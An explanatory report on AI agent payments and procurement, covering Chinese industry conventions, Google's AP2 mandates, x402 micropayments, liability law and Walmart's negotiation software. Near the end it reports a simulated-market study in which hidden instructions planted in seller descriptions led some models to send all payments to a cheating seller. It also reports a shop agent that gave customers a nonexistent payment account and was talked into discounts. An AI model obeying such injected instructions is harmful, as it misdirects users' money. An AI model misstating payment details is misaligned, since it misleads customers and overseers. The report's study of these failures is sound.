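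The convention applies to the association's members that manage accounts, process transactions, serve merchants or clear payments made through agents. It asks them to explore Know Your Agent checks, which would establish whose agent is acting and what it may do. Banks and payment companies already have to verify their customers under "know your customer" rules, but those rules cover only people and companies. Yang Tao, the deputy director of a Chinese finance research institute, told Beijing Business Today that agents have no common identity in the payment system. If one user authorises several agents, Yang said, a payment company can't readily link them or trace odd behaviour to a particular one, so it may have to block the user's whole account when only the agent that books travel has gone wrong.

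China UnionPay, the country's bank card network, began working on the problem before the convention appeared. Its open framework for agent payments, published in April, gives each agent an identity and turns the user's request into structured limits that the parties can check during the transaction. UnionPay International's *中國銀聯發布智能體支付開放協議框架 構建開放、可控、安全、信任的智能支付新生態* (2026) reports five test transactions on live systems, including one for a flight from Shanghai to Beijing. The flight feature was a pilot, open only to users on an approved list.

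Members must also define what an agent may do, verify the user's identity and intention to pay, and sign an agreement with the user that sets out who is responsible for what. Yang argues that current payment authorisations are too crude for this because they cover only a maximum amount and a billing cycle. He would add the category of goods, a list of permitted merchants, a time window and a way to withdraw consent. With only an amount to check, a payment company can't tell whether an agent that may spend 300 yuan should be buying groceries or concert tickets.

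To control risk, members are to classify agent payments by grade and type and use measures such as transaction limits. The convention doesn't appear to set a single limit for everyone. It also asks members to give users an easy way to switch agent payments off, and it bars exclusive deals, forced bundling and low-price subsidies that restrict users' choice.

*防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (Du, 2026) quotes the association's principle that whoever provides the payment service is responsible for it. Only licensed institutions may handle core functions such as accounts and clearing, and they are responsible for the security of the user's account, transactions, money and information. An agent's developer can't take over those functions by adding a "pay" button. But if the payment is secure and the agent buys the wrong item, it is less clear that the payment company has failed in any of these duties,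 and the user may still have to argue with the merchant or the developer.

### Three stages of autonomy

Du describes three stages in the development of agent payments. The association uses the names of the second and third in a filing rule that requires members to notify it before offering either to the public. The examples below apply the stage names to the purchases described above, except for the last example, which is hypothetical.

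| Stage | When the person decides | Example | Filing before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted payment | At each payment | A bubble tea ordered through Qwen | Not under this rule |
| Autonomous payment under preset conditions | Beforehand, within set terms | Leggings on Taobao at a target price | Required |
| Autonomous payment under general conditions | Beforehand, in broad terms | "Keep the household supplied" | Required |

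Before launching a service in the second or third stage, members must also test whether it works, is secure and meets ethical standards. They need human customer service, risk monitoring, an emergency plan and a way to roll back to an earlier state. These requirements are in addition to the limits users set. A person at the company has to decide that the service is ready before any user can authorise an agent through it.

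Wang Pengbo, an analyst at Botong Consulting, places most systems in the first stage. He told Du that fully autonomous payment had not yet spread widely and that most applications only assist with a transaction. In his August report, Wu also puts agent payments worldwide at the assisted stage, with a person still giving the final authorisation. Neither is an official classification by the association.

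Delegated purchasing on Taobao already seems to go further. The user confirms each purchase beforehand, but the agent decides when her conditions are met and pays without checking with her again. Alipay launched it three months before the convention, so it's unclear how a duty to file before launch applies to it.

A second convention, covering AI agents in general, followed on 4 November 2026. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) reports that Ant, Alibaba and Tencent were among the 20 organisations behind it. The organisations promised that users would keep final control over important matters and that automatic cut-offs would stop an agent that behaves abnormally. How often people have to confirm will depend partly on whether small purchases, such as a 40-yuan dinner, count as important matters.

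### What Lu Lei and Han Xinyi want solved first

At the payment industry's forum in late August, Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the central bank, gave two reasons for his caution, according to Wu. The first is that agents built on large models give partly random outputs, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. Lu warned that blindly giving them power over transactions would damage the trust on which payments depend. The second is that existing rules and dispute procedures assume that a person makes the final decision. If an agent starts the payment, the customer may have authorised the agent but not that purchase, so asking whether they authorised the payment may not resolve the dispute.

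Better models would help with the first problem but not the second. Even an agent that rarely made mistakes would occasionally buy something its user didn't want, and someone would have to bear the cost. According to etnet's *《神州金融》人行副行長陸磊：提升支付工具多元化和支付生態多樣性*, Lu urged companies to balance development with safety and to carry out the convention.

He also wants common standards. Caixin's *央行陆磊讲述智能体支付的四个“时代之问” 坚持规则和标准先行* (2026) quotes him as saying that card networks, payment companies and technology firms in China and abroad had published more than ten agent-payment protocols in a year. According to Caixin's summary of the speech, incompatible systems are normal at first but could become barriers and weaken China's influence over the industry. The motive is therefore partly commercial and national, although a shared standard would also make it easier to recognise the same agent on different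 networks.

Caixin's *支付宝董事长韩歆毅：当Agent替人买单，如何做到“可信支付”？* (2026) reports that Han, who is also Alipay's chairman, named three unsolved problems at the same forum. Companies need a reliable way to identify an agent, an agreed scale for how much it may do by itself, and a rule for who is liable. These problems depend on one another because a payment company would struggle to give trusted agents higher spending limits without a way to identify them, and it will hesitate to raise those limits while nobody knows who pays for a mistake.

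At another conference on 10 September, Han said that the industry had done relatively little on authorisation, identity and the assessment of agents, and that winning users' trust would take time. UDN's *從KYC到「KYA」！AI支付進入場景落地比拼時期* (2026) reports that Ant International announced a project the same day with Visa and Mastercard to make their Know Your Agent systems recognise one another. Han's caution is somewhat more credible because his company would gain from more agent purchases. But Ant also develops identity and trust systems, so it would profit from filling the gaps he describes.

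Ant already advertises less frequent approval on Alipay+, its network for linking digital wallets across borders. An Alipay+ protocol lets agents pay in the background. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* offers wallet companies a system in which users approve limits beforehand and agents then pay within them, without "manual confirmation for every small transaction".

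## Payments approved in advance or made between machines

With advance authorisation, the user approves an instruction instead of each payment, as in Alipay's delegated purchasing on Taobao and the spending limits OpenAI plans for ChatGPT Wallet. This is difficult because, as PayPal explains to developers, payment systems tie authentication, authorisation and accountability to a user who is present at checkout. When the user is absent, the shop and the user's bank need other evidence of consent. Software can also pay other software for data or computing power, often in amounts so small that asking a person to approve each payment would cost more than the payment itself.

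### The mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a shared way to supply that evidence. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase. According to AP2's roadmap, the first version covered card-type payments made while the user was present. Version 0.2, the current one, also covers purchases made while the user is away. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for passwordless sign-in.

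AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider, the company that supplies the payment token. Either mandate can be open, setting terms for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, applying to one finished basket.

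If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs it. A screen called the trusted surface then shows her the basket and the payment. This screen must run without a language model, because AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and so treat every agent as a possible attacker. She confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check, which signs both closed mandates.

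If a shopper wants the agent to buy while she is away, the agent first restates her request as it understands it. She then approves open mandates that contain her terms and the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. Once the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends both sets. Ordinary software at the merchant and the credential provider compares the purchase with her terms.

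| Mandate | Contents | Signer if the user is present | Signer if the user is absent | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable products, quantities and shops | Not needed | User or agent's provider | Merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | Not needed | User or agent's provider | Credential provider, network, payment processor |
| Closed checkout | The exact basket | User or agent's provider | Agent | Merchant |
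| Closed payment | The exact amount and payee | User or agent's provider | Agent | Credential provider, network, payment processor |

The table includes the provider because AP2 lets the company behind an agent sign for the user after she confirms on its screen. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the sample mandate for a $199 pair of gold sneakers carries a provider's key. When the provider signs, the user doesn't have to manage her own key. But if she and the company later dispute what she agreed to, the main evidence will be a record that the company signed.

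For repeat payments, an open mandate can also set a frequency and a total budget. The budget would stop the faulty office agent that placed the same $400 order five times, provided somebody tracks its spending. For one-off purchases, AP2 forbids an agent from trying a second basket under the same mandate until it receives a rejection for the first. A hijacked agent might ignore this rule. Payment companies may block the duplicate, but the specification doesn't require them to.

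AP2 includes sample programs that demonstrate the user-absent mode, one for cards and one for the x402 protocol described below. Worldline, a payment processor, urges merchants to prepare for this mode and gives the example of an agent that buys new sneakers on their release date if they cost less than €250. Neither the sample programs nor Worldline's example shows that customers are buying this way yet. The closest live case is Alipay's delegated purchasing, which is part of Alipay's own payment system.

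### The wrong shoes for $115

Suppose a runner tells her agent to buy a particular road shoe for no more than $120 by Friday. The agent drafts the mandates and lists two product codes as acceptable, one for the road shoe and one for the same brand's trail version, which has almost the same name. She assumes they are two colours of the same shoe and approves the mandates. On Thursday the agent buys the trail shoe for $115 in a clearance sale that doesn't allow returns.

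| Check | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The product code is on the approved list | Merchant | Passes |
| The shop is on the approved list | Merchant and credential provider | Passes |
| The price is no more than $120 | Credential provider and network | Passes |
| The payment date is no later than Friday | Credential provider and network | Passes |
| The mandate matches the basket the merchant signed | Merchant | Passes |
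| She can return the shoes | Nobody | No check |

If the agent had listed only the road shoe, the merchant's software would have rejected the order. The product check is therefore useful, but it depends on a list that the agent wrote and the user approved. Her limit also keeps her from losing more than $120. AP2's documentation likewise describes the protection against a poor choice as a bound on the worst case.

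The missing check on returns is easier to fix. In AP2's sample purchase, the basket that the merchant signs already includes a return policy, but none of the standard terms refers to it. Developers can define new terms, so they could add one for "returnable only". The merchant can also refuse to proceed until the user comes back to confirm, which AP2 suggests for requests that don't name a specific product. But this request does name one, and a shop clearing old stock has little reason to interrupt the sale.

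UCP, the documentation of a companion standard for online shopping, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds. Both provide that protection in this example, but the runner still has the wrong shoes.

### Who bears the loss

US law treats a user's dispute with her bank separately from her dispute with the company that runs the agent. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles, the law on the first is largely settled. A user who gives her credentials to someone else, human or AI, is generally responsible for what they do with them, unless she told the bank that she had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

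If she paid by debit card, the transfer is covered by Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The regulation presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent then goes beyond what she intended. The rule depends on her decision to hand over the credentials, which she made before the agent chose any shoes, so she would probably bear the $115 herself.

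A credit card gives the buyer more protection. Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment counts as authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which an agent that exceeds its instructions arguably has. The buyer can also dispute goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. This rule assumes she knows what she agreed to and can compare it with what arrived. If the agent's order binds her and the shop sent what was ordered, her claim is weak. If the card issuer sides with her anyway, the shop usually bears the loss.

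The shop could therefore lose $115 even though it made no mistake. According to the alert, some buyers who merely dislike the agent's choice will claim there was a delivery problem. Large merchants can use contracts to pass this risk to the agent's platform, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders. It would apply if a company's AI purchasing agent paid a supplier by wire. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The human decision is the company's agreement to the procedure, which may be years old. An agent that holds the right key can satisfy the procedure even when it is paying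 for the wrong goods.

EU law requires human approval much closer to the payment. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a person who starts an electronic payment must normally pass strong customer authentication by proving her identity with two of three things: something she knows, something she has and something she is. For an online payment, she must also see the amount and payee, and the resulting code is valid only for that amount and payee. A shopper who approves "up to €120, from any of these shops" in advance can't meet this requirement, because the final amount and payee haven't been set.

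Banks may skip the check for payments of up to €30 within cumulative limits, for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and for shops the customer has marked as trusted. Payment companies with low fraud rates may also skip it for low-risk payments of up to €500, which could cover the shoes. The check is also not needed when the merchant starts the payment under an agreement the user authenticated earlier. In that case, the user can claim a refund within eight weeks if the agreement gave no exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. A charge of €115 under a limit of €120 would be unlikely to qualify.

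European consumer law would help her more than payments law would. Online buyers can usually withdraw from a purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so a shop couldn't normally refuse to take back ordinary running shoes, even if she bought them in a clearance sale.

In the US, her remaining option is a claim against the company that runs the agent, though few people would sue over $115. No statute settles this, so a court would apply common-law principles to what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The mandate would help the company because it shows that she approved the trail shoe's product code. She could reply that the agent wrote the list and that its screen misled her.

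A written instruction can also leave out something obvious. The alert describes a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that she implicitly required a ticket she could use. More precise mandates would reduce such disputes, but nobody can list every condition in advance.

### x402: paying as part of a web request

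The mandates are meant for purchases worth someone's attention, at least beforehand. Visa distinguishes these purchases, which suit cards, from small, frequent payments between programs, usually well under a dollar. x402 is the most widely used protocol for payments between programs. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched it in May 2025, and the Linux Foundation now looks after it. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply that the web's designers reserved in 1997 for a payment system that was never introduced.

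Consider an agent that is writing a market report and needs one record from a data service:

1. The agent requests the record as it would request any web page.
2. The service replies with code 402, a price of two cents, an address to pay and the digital currencies it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for two cents, and the agent sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
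4. A third company, called a facilitator, checks the authorisation, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network's fee.
5. The service delivers the record.

The agent needs no account with the service, and no person takes part. Payment is almost always in USDC, a digital token designed to keep the value of the US dollar (a "stablecoin"). *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), by Hodge of the blockchain analytics company TRM, found that USDC accounted for 99.6% of payments by value. A card would be impractical because its fixed fee could exceed the two-cent payment.

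Answers from AI models are the largest category of purchases by AI agents, followed by data and search services, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which summarises a report by the analytics company Chainalysis. One answer might cost two cents, and a piece of generated code eight cents.

Once the blockchain has recorded a transfer, the payer can't reverse it, and there is no card issuer to hear a dispute. This hardly matters for one useless two-cent record, but an agent stuck in a loop could buy the record 100,000 times and spend $2,000 without making a large payment. Hodge points out that controls designed for human purchases miss this pattern because each payment is far below the usual value thresholds, while the number of payments is far above the usual count thresholds. A cap on total spending would work better, and the simplest is to keep little money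 in the agent's wallet, as WeChat Pay users do with its AI card.

### How much of x402 is agents

Ishtiaque (2026) reports in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* that Chainalysis counted about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the end of September 2026. FintecDaily reports more than 165 million payments across all blockchains, worth over $50 million. Hodge counted more payments, 198.9 million on three blockchains by early September. His total value is similar, at $52.7 million, so the dollar figure is more reliable than the number of payments.

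These totals imply an average of about 27 to 30 cents, well above the typical payment. In the Chainalysis data, 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, so a small number of large transfers must raise the average. iProUP's *Agentes de IA hicieron 66,3 millones de pagos con stablecoins* reports that 8.7 million transfers in the busiest week of the year totaled about $368,000, or four cents each. Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent, but its totals of $15.0 million and 109.6 million payments give an average of about 14 cents.

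Some of the traffic is fake. Sellers can pay themselves, or send money in a circle, to make a service look popular. Artemis, a data company that tries to identify such payments, classed an average of 64% of transactions as artificial from November 2025 to early February 2026, with a peak of 90% on one day, according to the crypto research firm Four Pillars. Another Four Pillars article puts the share in the 20% range by about January 2026, down from around 90% in the early days. Forkast cites an Artemis estimate of roughly half. A steep fall during the winter could explain much of the difference between these figures. Artemis keeps its method secret so that cheats can't adapt to it, which means outsiders can't check its estimates.

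Hodge, who publishes his criteria, removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This cut the total by about half, to $25.6 million. An ordinary script can make the same request as an agent and leave an identical record, so he used two tests to estimate how much of the remaining money came from agents. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller.

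Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million passed Hodge's tests for spending by agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. Hodge says this may be too low, because an agent that buys the same service at the same price every day would look like a script. Even if his stricter test missed nine-tenths of agents' spending, the total would be only about $1.5 million. PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto's Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) also cautions that genuinely autonomous commerce is harder to establish than the payment counts suggest. x402 shows that software can pay without human approval at very large scale, but it is much weaker evidence that agents make good decisions about what to buy.

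### Whether to stop asking every time

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that ChatGPT Wallet's requirement that users approve every purchase will not and should not last. She calls an agent that has to ask each time "a faster checkout button, not an agent". Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of the company Integria AI.

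She is plainly right about payments between machines. At the office manager's rate of $5 for five minutes, three seconds of review cost five cents, which is more than the typical x402 payment. Her case is weaker for shoes and holidays. The agent has already done the slow work of searching and comparing by the time it asks for approval, and a few seconds of review cost little compared with a $115 mistake.

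In her own example, an agent with a $5,000 budget books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that leaves out checked bags. A user who saw the flights on an approval screen before payment might well notice the wrong dates, but would be less likely to notice the missing bags. The hotel's address alone wouldn't tell the user how far it was from the beach.

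Wagman wants to keep some role for the user, through mandates that record priorities, acceptable trade-offs and the conditions under which the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That instruction is a form of exception review, and it would have stopped the purchase of the clearance-sale shoes. The Mondaq alert recommends something similar, with a pause for unusual merchants or amounts and for new ways of paying. According to the alert, making users review the terms of every purchase would reduce risk further but make the product less attractive. The remaining disagreement is about which purchases justify interrupting the user.

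It is harder to say who should pay when an agent stays within its budget but misunderstands the task. Wagman's candidates are the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent obtained better terms for itself, the platform that ranked the options and the company that processed the payment. She says no rule decides among them. The alert says existing law mostly protects banks, but it also describes the dispute between users and agent providers as open.

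She suggests settling the question in advance, for example by making whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply bear it. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips: whichever party had not adopted the technology became liable for certain counterfeit fraud, which gave it a strong reason to upgrade. In the shoe case, the agent's provider could probably have prevented the loss most cheaply, by comparing the two product descriptions and warning about the no-returns policy. A provider that had to pay for such errors would have a reason to improve its agent and to ask for approval more often, so liability rules could determine how many checkpoints remain.

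Visa acknowledges in its research with Artemis that it isn't obvious who should be responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing, and that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that has passed through a chain of agents. According to the Mondaq alert, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. A company that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it. Banks can also restrict or forbid agents' use of their cards.

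Wagman also wants agents to owe their users a duty of loyalty, as some financial advisers do. OpenAI takes no share of purchases for now, but Meta plans to, and a company that earns money from merchants has a reason to make its agent favour the ones that pay. Checking a purchase against the user's mandate wouldn't reveal this bias, because a shoe that earns the platform a commission can meet every term the user set. Wagman doubts that private standards will settle liability, since each company that helps to write them would prefer others to bear the losses.

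## Procurement: agents that negotiate with suppliers and place orders

A company's procurement department chooses suppliers, agrees terms with them and orders what the company needs. Shopping agents mostly accept or refuse a posted price, whereas procurement agents may also bargain over the price, the payment date and the right to end a contract. In one of the best-documented examples, the retailer Walmart has used negotiation software from the California company Pactum since 2021.

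The software mainly negotiates contracts that nobody negotiated before. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, companies normally negotiate only with their major suppliers, which make up about 20% of suppliers but 80% of spending. The remaining "tail-end" suppliers get take-it-or-leave-it standard terms, because a small contract doesn't justify days of a buyer's time.

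### What Walmart's buyers decide beforehand

When Walmart announced its pilot, Chain Store Age reported that Pactum's analysts begin by mapping the customer's "value function", which is roughly how much the customer values each possible concession. The buyer and the department that needs the goods then define which trades the software may offer. The customer might pay a supplier earlier in return for a discount, or give 60 days' written notice instead of keeping the right to cancel at will.

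Suppose a buyer spends $200,000 a year on shopping-cart repairs and pays each invoice after 60 days. If money costs her company 6% a year, paying 30 days sooner would cost about $1,000 a year ($200,000 × 0.06 × 30/365), while a 2% discount would save $4,000. She could set the software to request 2% in exchange for earlier payment and accept as little as 1%. Even at 1%, the company would gain about $1,000 a year. If the supplier refuses 1%, the present terms stay in place.

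The software can then agree on 1.5% with the supplier's sales manager without asking the buyer, because she approved the limits in advance. MIT Sloan Management Review says the buyer "steps out of the process" once the tool is running. Darren Carithers, a Walmart vice-president, said in 2023 that his team enters its requirements and the software reports the result at the end (Lidovky.cz, *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*). If the supplier asks for something outside the limits, such as a three-year exclusive contract, the request goes back to the buyer's team, according to Pactum's *Capture savings*.

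The 2023 version of Pactum's tool may be closer to a workflow than to an agent that plans its own steps. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the outcomes of such tools as deterministic, which it says rules out surprises. Deterministic outcomes protect Walmart from a clause that a model invents during a negotiation, but not from a mistake in the settings. If the buyer of cart repairs misread her company's cost of money as 0.6%, she might set the lowest acceptable discount at 0.1%, and each deal on those terms would lose almost $800. The software can run 2,000 negotiations at once, so the same mistake could cost about $1.6 million if that many suppliers of the same size accepted. A buyer who negotiated the contracts herself could make the same mistake, but she would have much longer to notice it.

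### From a pilot to regular use

Walmart first used the chatbot to renegotiate contracts with tail-end suppliers in one country. By April 2023 it said it had reached deals with about 68% of the suppliers it approached and had saved an average of 3% since the programme began in late 2021. MIT Sloan Management Review reports average savings of 7% to 10% after Walmart added mid-sized suppliers and more countries. The wider range of suppliers may explain the difference, or the two sources may count benefits such as later payment differently.

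Neither figure shows how well a human buyer would have done with the same suppliers. Many of these suppliers had never negotiated with Walmart, so the savings are good evidence that software can handle negotiations that otherwise wouldn't happen, but weaker evidence that it could replace a human buyer on a large contract.

The figures on supplier satisfaction may also be unreliable. MIT Sloan Management Review, drawing on an article co-written by a Walmart vice-president, reports surveys in which 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, citing a company release, says 83% found it easy to use. The release may refer to a later survey or give the 83% for the wrong question. Suppliers who refused a deal may also have been less likely to answer. Thunderbird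 School of Global Management's teaching case *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, which covers Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

In 2023 Walmart used the software to negotiate for things the company uses, such as office supplies and shopping carts, but not for the products on its shelves, according to CWI's *Negotiating with a robot*. It seems to have since extended the software to more important purchases. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart now also uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items, without human approval. At Maersk, by contrast, a person approves the final agreement. Since both companies use negotiation chatbots, the approval looks like Maersk's choice rather than a limit of the technology.

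The current size of Walmart's programme is hard to establish. Procurement Magazine (2026) says the retailer uses Pactum "at scale" to negotiate payment terms and price discounts. Pactum claims more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending under management, though its software hasn't necessarily negotiated over that money. It says one customer, Honeywell, has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations. An older figure of more than $7 billion for Walmart International covers automated negotiation in general, which at Walmart includes electronic auctions where suppliers bid against one another.

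### Whether suppliers send agents too

The 2023 accounts of Walmart's system all describe a person negotiating for the supplier. Suppliers have since begun to use AI too, although it isn't clear how many let it negotiate. In a 2025 survey reported by AI News, 94% of procurement leaders said their suppliers were already using AI to shape negotiations. That figure could include suppliers whose sales managers only use a chatbot to draft replies, and the respondents were describing other companies' behaviour. In the same survey, 39% feared that automation could commit their own company to a bad deal without enough human oversight.

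Steve Maucieri, chief executive of the US company Genuine Cable Group, told MIT Sloan Management Review that he expected many of his customers to use chatbots to negotiate with his firm. At the time, the firm was training its own chatbot to negotiate with its suppliers.

A supplier's agent could discover a buyer's fixed limits more easily than a person could. Buyers that use Pactum can click once to restart negotiations with suppliers that declined. If the second offer were better than the first, an agent that dealt with many such buyers could learn to decline once before accepting. A human sales manager could learn this too, but an agent could test it on hundreds of contracts.

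### How much other companies delegate

Most companies give their agents less freedom than Walmart does. In 2026 the consultancy BCG surveyed more than 200 technology chiefs, procurement leaders and specialist buyers in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region about how they buy technology. It distinguishes three modes:

- **Assistive:** the agent makes recommendations, and people make every decision and take every action.
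- **Low-level autonomy:** the agent carries out the work, but people approve significant decisions before they take effect.
- **High-level autonomy:** the agent decides and acts within boundaries that the company has set.

BCG found that a clear majority of companies keep a human in control. But the middle mode includes both companies that approve every order and companies that approve only contracts above $1 million and hardly ever see what their agents do.

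Respondents cited several obstacles to wider use: 71% named trust in autonomous decisions, 66% named security and intellectual property risks, and 53% named accountability for what agents do. BCG presents human intervention as an obstacle to autonomy. Its interviewee from a European retailer complained that people still spend time validating outputs and tracing data problems. But if staff are finding data problems, at least some of that checking is useful.

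The research firm Forrester surveyed 261 procurement leaders in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region for a study dated February 2026. Zycus, a procurement software company, commissioned it. All the respondents were directors or above, and 56% were top executives, according to Zycus' *Don't Delegate AI*. Zycus' *Agentic AI in Procurement* (2026) gives more of the results:

| Activity | What the leaders reported | Share |
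|---|---|---|
| Analysis of spending | AI agents deployed | 48% |
| Accounts payable | AI agents deployed | 39% |
| Ordering through to payment | AI agents deployed | 38% |
| Small purchases (tail spend) | Comfortable with high autonomy | 52% |
| Small purchases (tail spend) | High autonomy deployed | 18% |
| High-value or strategic sourcing | Expect people to keep control | 75% |
| Escalations and exceptions | Expect people to keep control | 69% |
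| Planning and budgeting | Expect people to keep control | 67% |

Zycus calls the 34-point difference in tail spend a gap between intent and action, but being comfortable with something isn't the same as planning to do it. Zycus also sells an agent that negotiates these purchases. The company reports that autonomy is highest in accounts payable, at 63%. Only 39% have deployed agents there, so 63% can't be the share of all respondents whose agents already work with high autonomy.

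Christoph Menne, a partner at the consultancy apsolut, says in SAP's *Agentic AI can help CPOs automate work, cut costs* that some European customers are starting to leave purchases of low-value items and services entirely to agents. He doesn't say how many.

People outside procurement may set an agent's limits. In the Forrester survey, 42% said procurement defines the company's vision for AI, while 32% said procurement defers to the IT department. Where it defers, a default that IT chose for all software could determine which supplier contracts a buyer sees.

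### Limits, separate duties and three-way matching

Companies controlled employees' purchases long before AI, and they can use the same controls on agents. A purchase limit is the largest order an employee may place without a manager's approval. An agent with its own account in the purchasing system can have a limit too, just as an office manager might need approval for orders above $1,000.

Separation of duties means that different people request a purchase, approve it, confirm the delivery and release the payment, so an employee who wants to pay a fake supplier needs a colleague's help. An agent with the access rights of several employees could undo this protection. If it places the order, records the delivery and pays, a single mistake or hidden instruction can affect every step.

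Three-way matching compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. If they agree, the company can pay without further review. If they don't, the system holds the payment. Suppose an office needs 50 chairs, and a fair price is $90 each:

| What went wrong | Order | Delivery | Invoice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier overcharged | 50 at $90 | 50 | 50 at $99 | Held |
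| Five chairs are missing | 50 at $90 | 45 | 50 at $90 | Held |
| The agent accepted a poor price | 50 at $120 | 50 | 50 at $120 | Paid |
| The agent ordered too many | 500 at $90 | 500 | 500 at $90 | Paid |

Matching compares the invoice and the delivery with the purchase order, so it catches the supplier's mistakes but not mistakes in the order itself. When an agent does the ordering, the company has to rely more on purchase limits, approval before the order goes out, and staff who notice a wrong delivery when it arrives. Services such as landscaping involve no goods to count, so somebody has to confirm that the work was done.

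Agents can also help people resolve a mismatch. In an example from SAP, a supplier emails about a late invoice. The agent checks whether the goods arrived, whether the invoice is eligible for payment and whether the company has already paid. It then suggests several actions, and an employee chooses one. This saves her time searching the records, but she depends on the agent to have searched them correctly.

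### Agents on both sides of a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents trade with no person to approve the deals. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which buyer agents represented customers and seller agents represented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A buyer agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for one of the offers it received.

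The researchers scored each purchase by this formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of what the customer wants. If a customer wants an outdoor table and a dish that costs $10 on average, a restaurant that offers both for $9 scores $11. A restaurant that charges $7 but has no outdoor tables scores minus $7, because the customer has paid for something that doesn't meet the request.

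With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models did better than a rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu but ignored requirements such as outdoor tables. When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better than this.

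The agents also tended to take the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, although in the least biased case, GPT-4.1 with contractors, the first offer had a 4.5-fold advantage over the third. Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but an agent can't check that without waiting for them.

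A buyer who approved only the final order might miss this problem, just as a shopper might miss the better lamp that an agent overlooked. Many purchasing departments already require several quotes before choosing a supplier, which would help. Software could enforce this rule by blocking payment until three offers have arrived or a deadline has passed. The experiment didn't test such a rule.

Some sellers in the simulation also tried to cheat by adding invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send all their payments to the cheating seller. A company can't assume that a test of one model applies to another, and newer models have since surpassed all of these. Bansal and colleagues recommend that agents assist people rather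 than replace them, particularly in high-stakes transactions. Their results support some outside check on the agents, but the study had no human buyers, so it can't show how much a person would have improved the outcome.

### A shop agent with an agent as its manager

Anthropic's experiment with a small shop in its San Francisco office comes closer to testing whether another agent can do an approver's job. *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent called Claudius ran a fridge of snacks with the help of Andon Labs, an AI safety company. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people restocked the shelves.

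Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees talked it into giving them discounts and free items. One pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees and so qualified for the staff discount. Claudius then announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

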